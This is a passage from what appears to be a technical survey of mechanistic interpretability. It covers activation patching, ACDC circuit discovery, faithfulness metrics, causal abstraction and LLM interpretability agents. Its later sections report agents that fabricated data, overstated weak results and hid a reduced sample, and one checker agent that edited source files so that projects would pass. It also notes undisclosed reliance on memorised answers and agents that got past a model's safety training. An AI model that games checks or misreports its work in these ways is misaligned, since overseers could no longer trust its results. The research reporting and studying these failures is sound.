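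Some of this variation is legitimate. A feature for programming code should score differently on GitHub than on Wikipedia, although the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. The ICC can also be low because the features are equally easy to label, which leaves little variance between them. The simulation results may also be worse than the original method's. The prompt that van der Ben and colleagues published asks for one number per text, whereas OpenAI's simulator predicted one per token, and a correlation calculated from a few numbers can vary widely by chance.

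An agent could reduce this kind of noise on its own by scoring each label on many draws and averaging, but this would not reveal a shortcut present in every draw. Chen points out that varying the settings and comparing the scores will miss a cue that all the settings share.

### Controls that make a score evidence

Chen proposes comparing each score with the best rule that ignores the label. Such a rule may use the positions of tokens, the marks and the order of the passages, but neither the label nor the text. If *B* is the best score that any of these rules reaches on the same test, a score counts as evidence about a label only when

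score with the real label > *B*, and score with a shuffled label ≤ *B*

The city label fails on the taxi passage because its score of 0.875 only equals that of the middle-token rule. Jev's result on the web-text windows passes. Jev scored 0.331 with real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best fixed-position rule Chen could find, even after looking at the answers, scored 0.015.

The two conditions detect different faults. Shuffling the labels exposes a scorer that doesn't use them. The label-free rule shows when a test can be passed without the labels, even if the scorer didn't pass it that way. Llama's fuzzing score of about 0.86 means little on the original items, where counting marks does better, but the same score is much more informative once the mark counts match and the counting rule is at chance.

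Neither condition shows that a feature came from training, since a feature labeled "the word *papers*" could meet both in a random network. To test for this, researchers need to train an SAE on a randomized copy of the network and label its features in the same way. This control can show that the trained network's features score higher or have more complex labels on average, but it can't show that any particular feature came from training, because a feature in the trained network has no counterpart in the random copy.

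An agent with a collection of text (level 3) could compute all three controls without asking anyone for the right labels, which supports P3. The weakness is that *B* covers only the rules that somebody has thought of. Chen had to study the software that built the tests to find the counting rule, and examining the subject network would not have revealed it.

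## Testing a claimed circuit by changing the network

Prediction scores compare a label with activations from the unmodified network. An intervention changes the network, so it can show that a part helps cause a behavior and doesn't merely accompany it. Because the weights are frozen, researchers can run the same sentence twice, change one internal value the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Calculating from the weights gives stronger evidence but answers few questions. For the others, intervention is the strongest internal check.

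### One sentence, three runs

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes it. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right name is "Mary". The researchers measured the logit (the network's raw score for a possible next token) of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

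Activation patching finds the parts responsible. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network reads the original sentence, and researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupt run, it reads a version without the crucial information. For example, the sentence might mention three different people, so that no name is the obvious answer.
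3. In the patched run, researchers repeat one of these runs but give one component the activation it had in the other.

Putting a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1, the component mattered. Putting a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether that component is enough to restore the right answer.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They patched single paths as well as whole components, changing what a head sends to particular later parts of the network while leaving the rest of its output unchanged. They found that three late heads, the "Name Movers", copy an earlier name into the answer. Other heads direct the Name Movers away from "John", and still earlier ones detect that "John" has appeared twice. In effect, GPT-2 finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the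 other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Eight of the heads are backups, and other studies leave them out and use the remaining 18 heads in six groups.

### Removing one edge at a time

This took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. People still choose the behavior, the prompts and the level of detail. The algorithm treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge joins two nodes if one reads what the other wrote. ACDC then works as follows:

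1. Start with the full graph and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupt run.
3. Measure how far the network's output probabilities now are from the original ones.
4. If removing the edge adds less than a threshold τ to this distance, leave it out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
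5. Continue until every edge has had its turn. The remaining edges are the circuit.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the prompts. If the full network gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the reduced one gives it *q*(*t*), then

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)]

Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "John" 20%, and τ is 0.05. Removing one edge changes the probabilities to 70% and 30%. *D* is then about 0.03, which is below τ, so the edge stays out. Removing a second edge as well changes the probabilities to 50% and 50%. *D* rises to about 0.19, and this increase of 0.17 is above τ, so the second edge is kept.

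In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The ACDC algorithm kept 68 of the network's 32,000 edges, all of which human researchers had already found. But Conmy and colleagues report that it is not robust and fails with some settings.

Testing every edge separately is slow, so later methods estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes how steeply the output responds to each activation. The estimate for an edge is

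effect ≈ (corrupt activation − clean activation) × slope

Edge attribution patching assumes that the network's output changes linearly as an activation changes. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the slope at several points between the original and replacement activations, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that it had the best average result on a standard benchmark. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, optimizing over all of them at once.

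Researchers also now describe circuits in terms of smaller parts. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. The graphs use a substitute network that replaces the MLP blocks with more readable parts, so researchers still have to intervene on the original network to check the result. In OpenAI's deliberately sparse network, the quotation-mark circuit consists of individual neurons and weights.

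### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging how good a circuit is. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when they switch off everything outside the circuit *C*, and let *M* be the full network.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit does the task as well as the full network | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) |
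| Completeness | The two still match after losing the same parts | For every set *K* of parts in *C*, *F*(*C* without *K*) is close to *F*(*M* without *K*) |
| Minimality | Every part contributes | For every part *v*, there is a set *K* such that removing *v* after *K* changes *F* noticeably |

To switch off a head, they replaced its activation with the head's average activation over sentences that mention three unrelated people. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

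Their circuit scored 3.10 against the full network's 3.56, or 87%. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the network's score but was less complete. The full circuit failed the hardest completeness test too. Removing random heads or whole groups of heads affected the circuit and the network similarly, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the two scores differ by up to 3.09. In the minimality test, every head accounted for at least 1% of the original difference. Not all published circuits do this well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examines six of them and finds that removing 20% of the edges made little difference for two.

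### When a spare part hides a cause

Completeness matters because networks contain redundant parts. Take a network with two internal values, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the output

*y* = max(*h*₁, *h*₂)

If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 1, then *y* is 1. Setting either one to 0 changes nothing because the other is still 1, but setting both to 0 makes *y* 0. Someone who removes one part at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters, although together they fully determine the output.

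The reverse test solves this case. If a researcher starts with both values at 0 and restores either one, *y* becomes 1. But this test fails for *y* = min(*h*₁, *h*₂), where restoring only one value does nothing. So researchers need both tests. With many parts, they also need to try combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part.

ACDC handles max(*h*₁, *h*₂) slightly better because it doesn't put unimportant edges back. It removes *h*₁ because doing so doesn't change the output, then keeps *h*₂ because removing it would. The resulting circuit is *h*₂ alone, or *h*₁ alone if ACDC starts with *h*₂. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but both fail the completeness test. For example, without *h*₂, the first circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1.

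GPT-2 has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the eight backup heads took over. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper case on the same task, involving three edges in GPT-2. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

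They also changed the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer, which shouldn't affect the result. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

### Testing what the parts are supposed to do

A faithful circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers may still describe that computation incorrectly. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, introduced a method that tests the description too. An explanation of a part of the network implies that some details of the input don't matter to that part. If the explanation is correct, researchers can replace the part's activation with its activation on any other input that shares the details that do matter, and the network should behave as before.

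For example, the heads that detect the repeated "John" might pass on only the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Wang and colleagues ran a test much like this, replacing the heads' output with output from sentences that repeated a different name in the same position. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers away from "John". Changing the position information instead had at least 88% of that effect, so these heads mostly pass on a position.

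Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements that the explanation permits, throughout the network at once, and measures how much of the original performance remains. A specific explanation, such as that a head carries only a position, permits many replacements and is therefore easier to refute than a vague one, which permits few. A strict version of the method takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

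### Different removals, different scores

All these tests depend on what researchers put in place of the part they remove. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested Wang and colleagues' circuit in several reasonable ways. They removed whole heads or single edges, replaced them with averages or with activations from another sentence, and made these changes at every token or only at those the circuit leaves out. The original score was 87%. With other choices, it ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matches the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole network did.

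The percentage of the full network's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%.

Miller and colleagues argue that some of this variation is legitimate because different ways of removing activations test different things. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. They showed the same thing in a tiny network with a known circuit, where one edge carried only the position of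 each token. Zeroing that edge broke the network, but swapping in its value from another prompt did nothing, since positions are the same in every prompt. The edge therefore counts as part of the circuit only when the test is zeroing.

This is a good reply to the complaint that faithfulness has no single value, but it doesn't justify reporting a score without the method or explain the variation between sentences. With the method fixed, the circuit matched the network on average but differed widely from it on many individual sentences. Some tests are also too lenient. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

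### More than one right answer

Even if everyone agreed on a method, several explanations could still pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs *A* and *B* is 1. A network could do this by computing "*A* or *B*" and "not both" and combining them, or by checking separately for "*A* without *B*" and "*B* without *A*".

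A search of this network found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543, where a reading assigns a logical operation to every neuron. A second search started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions gave exactly the results each algorithm predicts. It found 159 such places, including matches for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, but more than one remained.

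Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but Chen and colleagues report something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a second circuit for the Mary-and-John task while penalizing any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46, so the circuits overlapped twice as much as expected by chance, even though the search discouraged overlap. When the researchers collected 20 such circuits, the 11 edges common to all of them were enough on their own to get over 90% of the answers right. Choosing a thousand edges to maximize accuracy is also a little like training a new network from pieces of the old one. It shows that those pieces can do the task, but it is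 weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally does it that way.

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed, but edges found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same tests did detect that difference. Counting circuits can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of mechanisms. These findings don't settle the XOR case, though, because the competing algorithms there have different intermediate steps.

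### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Choosing an algorithm first has a formal basis called causal abstraction. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. For example, an algorithm might have one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second person mentioned is the giver. In the Mary-and-John sentence, it is the second. If researchers replace the matching part of the network with its value from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the network should answer "John". They score the match by the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

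The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation can produce each output. A flexible enough map can identify the input from its activations and select whichever activations give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

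In their experiments, flexible maps reached 100% on the Mary-and-John task in Pythia models that had random weights and had learned nothing. This is the same failure as a high label score on a random network, but in a test that uses interventions.

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. With linear maps that can only rotate the coordinates, the match in the 410-million-weight Pythia became nearly perfect only after training, improving roughly as the model's own ability did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a nonlinear map. But restricting the maps assumes something about how networks store information, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

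Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed with a rule that no English speaker follows: use "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the network doesn't use it to choose verbs. The second makes the verb plural when it is positive. Both sentences are singular:

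| Sentence | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The man, after a swap along the diagonal | 0 | 0.5 | are |

A linear map can pick out the diagonal between the two coordinates. Moving the first sentence along this diagonal until it matches the second adds 1 to both coordinates and makes the verb plural. The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb only because the map linked the two. The researchers found such "parasite features" in a real Pythia model, using maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

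They also found a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, for the carry in addition. Changing it made the model answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64, as changing a carry variable should. Yet deleting the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently doesn't need them to add. This isn't conclusive, though, because another part of the model may have taken over, as in max(*h*₁, *h*₂).

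### Predictions about new sentences

A better defense is to test an explanation on inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' flexible maps did badly when the test sentences used names absent from training, which showed that the maps had memorized their examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes this check in its method, extracting circuits from 1,000 inputs per task and measuring them on 200 others.

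The most convincing new inputs are those for which the explanation predicts something surprising. If GPT-2 picks the name that hasn't been repeated, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day before John gives away the milk. GPT-2 then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, it preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time, so the added length wasn't the cause. An agent with access level 2 could write such sentences itself. The result supports the claim that GPT-2 relies on repetition, but any other explanation based on repetition would predict the same result.

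Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several surviving explanations may not matter if people only want to predict or control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison is fair for XOR, because there are only four possible inputs and every surviving explanation gets all four right. But nobody can test a language model on every input, so two explanations of it may agree on every sentence tested and disagree on an untested one that matters to an auditor.

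Interventions therefore support P3 only in part. They can show that removing certain heads in a particular way affects the choice of name in certain sentences, and they can rule out explanations that predict the wrong effects. To choose among the remaining explanations, an agent needs either an input for which they predict different effects or a rule about which descriptions to allow, and the weights don't contain that rule.

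## Agents that run their own circuit experiments

ACDC can select which edges of a network belong to a circuit, but a person still has to work out what the selected parts do. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that finds circuits, also automates "the search alone". Interpretability agents now attempt the rest of the work too, which is to think of an explanation, find an input on which it could fail, and revise it if it does.

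Such an agent forms a hypothesis about a component, tests it with an experiment and revises it based on the result. It repeats these steps until it accepts the hypothesis or its budget runs out.

### How MAIA tests a neuron

MAIA, the agent for image networks that Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is GPT-4V with a set of tools that it combines by writing short Python programs. It can look up the 15 photographs in a standard collection that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a description, and edit existing ones. In one run, it generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the wearer affected the neuron's activation. MAIA can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe what a set of images has in common. The copy gets no information about the earlier experiments, which is meant to limit confirmation bias.

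Nobody knows the correct labels for real neurons, so the researchers also built 85 artificial ones from an image-recognition system. Some respond to one thing, such as stripes, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two labels better matched the true description. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time. Human experts using the same tools labelled only a quarter of the neurons, and the judges preferred MAIA's label to theirs 53% of the time.

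MAIA's labels predicted activations less well when the researchers removed either the photographs or the image generator. An agent restricted to inputs it makes up (level 2) would therefore have done worse than one that also had real-world data (level 3). A better image generator improved the labels, so some of MAIA's errors came from its tools.

In a further test, the researchers used a classifier that had learned four dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background. MAIA experimented on 50 of the classifier's neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. A classifier retrained on those 22 scored 83.7% on images with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original and 70.5% for 22 neurons picked at random from the 50. MAIA had seen no images from the test set, so what it found about the neurons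 held on new images.

### Six circuits with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues built a similar agent for language models, using Claude Opus 4.1, and tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already explained:

| Task | Network | Parts in the circuit | Experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name who receives the drink (Mary and John) | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
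| Complete a date with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 |
| Finish an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall an object's color | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Given each task's prompts and circuit, the agent studied one part at a time with four tools. One shows which earlier tokens a head attends to, and another, the logit lens, converts a part's output directly into predictions of the next token. The agent could also use activation patching and list each token's position to choose where to apply the other tools. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and proposed experiments to tell them apart. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per part. Claude then grouped the parts by function without further experiments.

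In one run, an agent studied a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 Small. Its first results showed that the head attended to whoever was not giving the present. To test whether this depended on giving, the agent tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also changed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head promotes the name of a person who has not acted, but does not do this for companies. This conclusion describes the head's behavior well but omits the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the head away from the other name.

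GPT-5 graded each explanation by matching it to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. The agent's explanations were competitive with the experts' but not consistently as good. They were about as good as those of the one-shot system, in which the same model received a fixed set of results. The date task has only two descriptions to choose from, so a vague explanation could easily get the right match.

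### When the experts' answer is a poor standard

Some of the disagreements were not the agent's fault. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran the network on 150 texts from a general collection, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The head may do so more consistently on the original task's prompts, but its name implies that it does so on text in general.

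The box task has a similar problem. Its experts put 40 heads in one group that fetches the correct object. Over 500 prompts, one of these heads attended most to the correct object 90% of the time, and another did so only 2% of the time. An agent could lose points for describing the second head accurately.

Grading only the final answer also ignores how the agent reached it. The agent often tested its explanation on new sentences, which the one-shot system could not do. Haklay and colleagues consider this an important advantage that their scores could not measure. But the extra experiments did not bring the agent's answers closer to the experts', so their value, if any, is in showing where an explanation fails.

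The most serious problem is that Claude already knew some of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the components of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small, including all three Name Movers and all four S-Inhibition Heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so someone reading its reports would not have noticed the problem. On the box task, Claude said it did not know the published circuit but guessed a broadly similar mechanism.

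Removing the internet connection does not help with this, because the published answer is in the agent's own weights.

### Corrupting the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them. They shuffled each set of numbers and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

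With α = 0, Claude gets the true result, and with α = 1, only noise. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "store", and shuffling swaps the two values. With α = 0.5, both words get 0.45. With α = 0.8, "Mary" gets 0.24 and "store" gets 0.66, so the head wrongly appears to attend more to "store".

If Claude were reciting the published circuit from memory, noise should have little effect on its accuracy. On the Mary-and-John task, accuracy fell substantially for both the agent and the one-shot system once the noise level α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain their results. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have been relying on memory there, or it may have found the pattern despite the noise, since the right name still stands out across ten prompts when shuffling favors a different word in each one.

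The noise test would also not detect whether knowing the answer helps the agent interpret clean results. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might report nonsense when the results are nonsense, even if it knows the answer.

### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that uses no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the network's output almost unchanged. A head has two pairs of matrices that can be swapped separately. The query and key matrices (KQ) determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices (OV) determine what it writes. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average effect of the two swaps:

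distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD<sub>KQ</sub> + √JSD<sub>OV</sub>)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities change. It is the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old and new probabilities from their average. Suppose the network gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, and swapping KQ changes this to 50% each. The JSD is then about 0.05, and its square root is about 0.23. If swapping OV changes nothing, its square root is 0, so the distance, which averages the two square roots, is about 0.11.

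The researchers measured every pair of heads on 40 prompts per task, then scored each grouping by its average silhouette. For one head, this is

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the silhouette is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

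The last column below gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if groupings with higher silhouette scores always agree better with the experts, and about 0 if silhouette score and agreement are unrelated.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
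| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colors | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every task, which is good evidence that the check measures something related to function. The agent and the one-shot system also beat random groups. Neither was consistently better, so on this measure too, letting the model choose its own experiments did not clearly help.

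Pythia-160M is the exception, where the check did not track agreement with the experts at all. The experts' groups may be a poor standard there because this is the network with the doubtful previous-token head. Four of their seven groups also contain only one head, which has no other head to be interchangeable with.

An agent could run this check with only the network and some prompts, which supports P3. However, the check tests only how the agent groups the heads. If the agent groups the Name Movers correctly but describes them as punctuation detectors, the silhouette score stays the same. Two heads with different jobs may also look interchangeable if backup heads compensate for a swap, as they do when researchers switch off the Name Movers. Haklay and colleagues present the check as a proof of concept.

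### Circuits made from programs

Another way to avoid memorized answers is to use circuits that nobody has written papers about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), using 84 small transformers, each compiled from a short program. Further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known place. One network reads letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its MLP block marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. The researchers left out two networks for the Mary-and-John task because language models might have memorized it.

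Their agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, writes code for an intervention that could refute it, and decides whether the result supports it. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. At the end, it assigns each component to one of five categories, describes its role and says what the whole network does. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. They also tested three of them on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained network:

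| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Network's task described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Llama roles fully correct, out of 10 | 6 | 8 | 1 | – |

Always choosing the most common category would score 44%, so the category scores are less impressive than they look. The role descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model averaged only slightly above "partially correct" on them.

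The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fit their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code was reliable, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis untested.

Gemini described the small networks' tasks best but got the role of only one of the ten Llama components fully right. It often treated a component as a cause because the component's output matched the answer, although interventions showed that the component had little effect. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that success on compiled circuits may not carry over to trained ones.

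HYVE provides better evidence that the loop helps than Haklay and colleagues' comparison does. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage and kept each first hypothesis, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini, from 75% to 65% for Claude and from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. The drop for GPT-5.4 is only two or three networks.

The researchers also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running the same Claude model as HYVE but without HYVE's fixed stages. It described the tasks correctly just as often, 76.7% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed activations, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct description of what a network does is therefore poor evidence that the agent has found out how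 it does it.

### Rerunning the research

When an agent could guess the correct answer, someone has to check the experiments behind it, especially since agents tend to report success. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes agents that made up data when a bug blocked their experiment, called a weak score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", and mistook obvious errors for breakthroughs. Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent of the tests a program must pass, so an agent can't easily tell when its result is right.

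Bai and colleagues built an agent called MechEvalAgent to do this checking. It reads the plan, code and data behind a piece of interpretability research, reruns the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they extend to new data or another network. They used it to check 30 projects and found frequent reproducibility failures. AI agents carried out 20 of these projects, half of them attempts to replicate published work and half open-ended investigations.

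Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. In one project, an agent did not disclose that it had measured a correlation on only the first 20 examples. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset. In another project, a replication of the Mary-and-John circuit, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the network's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

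The 51 extra failures aren't all equally serious. Some concern repeated code, which the experts didn't count as a fault. MechEvalAgent also had more chances to find problems, because it ran three times and a failure in any run counted, while only one expert reviewed each project. The experts also co-wrote the study. Even so, many of the extra failures are easy to verify by running the code. MechEvalAgent was also faster, usually taking less than half an hour on the agents' projects, while the experts spent an average of 2.2 hours per project.

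The 20 failures that only people found mostly involved interpretation and scope. For example, an agent reported a neuron's effect on one translation task as its average effect across all tasks. MechEvalAgent also had faults like those it was looking for. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, and the researchers had to restrict its access. Chenhao Tan, one of the researchers, said in 2025 that they did not know how to evaluate the evaluator either.

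Rerunning the code supports P3 for claims that an agent ran the experiment it described and got the numbers it reported. It can confirm these claims from the closed materials alone, but it can't show that the agent interpreted the numbers correctly.

### What the freedom to experiment has added

Researchers can also test whether an agent's findings are useful. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presented agents that answer plain-language questions about a model by following the links in an attribution graph. The researchers tested whether the agents could detect misleading features, draw out knowledge that a model had learned to hide, and get past a model's safety training. The agents matched or beat task-specific methods that did not use the graph. This shows that agents can use attribution graphs, but it doesn't show that choosing their own path through the graph works better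 than reading it once.

For single features, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do compare the loop with a one-shot label. Their agent writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then uses the failures to revise the label. A revised label ranked first for about 80% of features with the two stronger models they tried, and for 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each comparison included up to four revised labels and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. These percentages are therefore weak evidence for the loop, although individual cases, such as the informal-French feature, show that it can correct a label.

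HYVE has the clearest measured gain so far, on small networks with known answers. On the six published circuits, Claude Opus 4.1 had more ways to test its explanations when it was free to experiment, but the explanations were not measurably better. Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and a stronger model might use that freedom better.

Newer models were tested on a different task, the search for SAE features in *SAEScientist-Bench* by Tan and colleagues. Models that ranked higher on a general index of AI ability also tended to find better features (a rank correlation of 0.80), but the gains between neighboring models are small. Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.4 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 62.6, a gap smaller than the older model's variation between runs. Better models were better experimenters, but because every agent chose its own experiments, the study did not measure how much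 the experimenting itself contributed.

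## Explanations checked by calculation alone

Rerunning an agent's code confirms its numbers, but someone still has to judge whether its explanation in words fits them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids this step by asking for an explanation that is a number. In ARC's view, explaining why a network performs well means calculating how well it performs from its weights, rather than by averaging its results on examples. Anyone with the network can then run it on many inputs and see how close the calculation came. Nobody has to supply a label or judge its wording, so this approach comes closer to satisfying P3 than any of the tests described so far.

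### Calculating an average without sampling

ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate. Suppose we want the average output of a neuron with weights 1 and −1 and no constant, which outputs max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂). Assume its inputs are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

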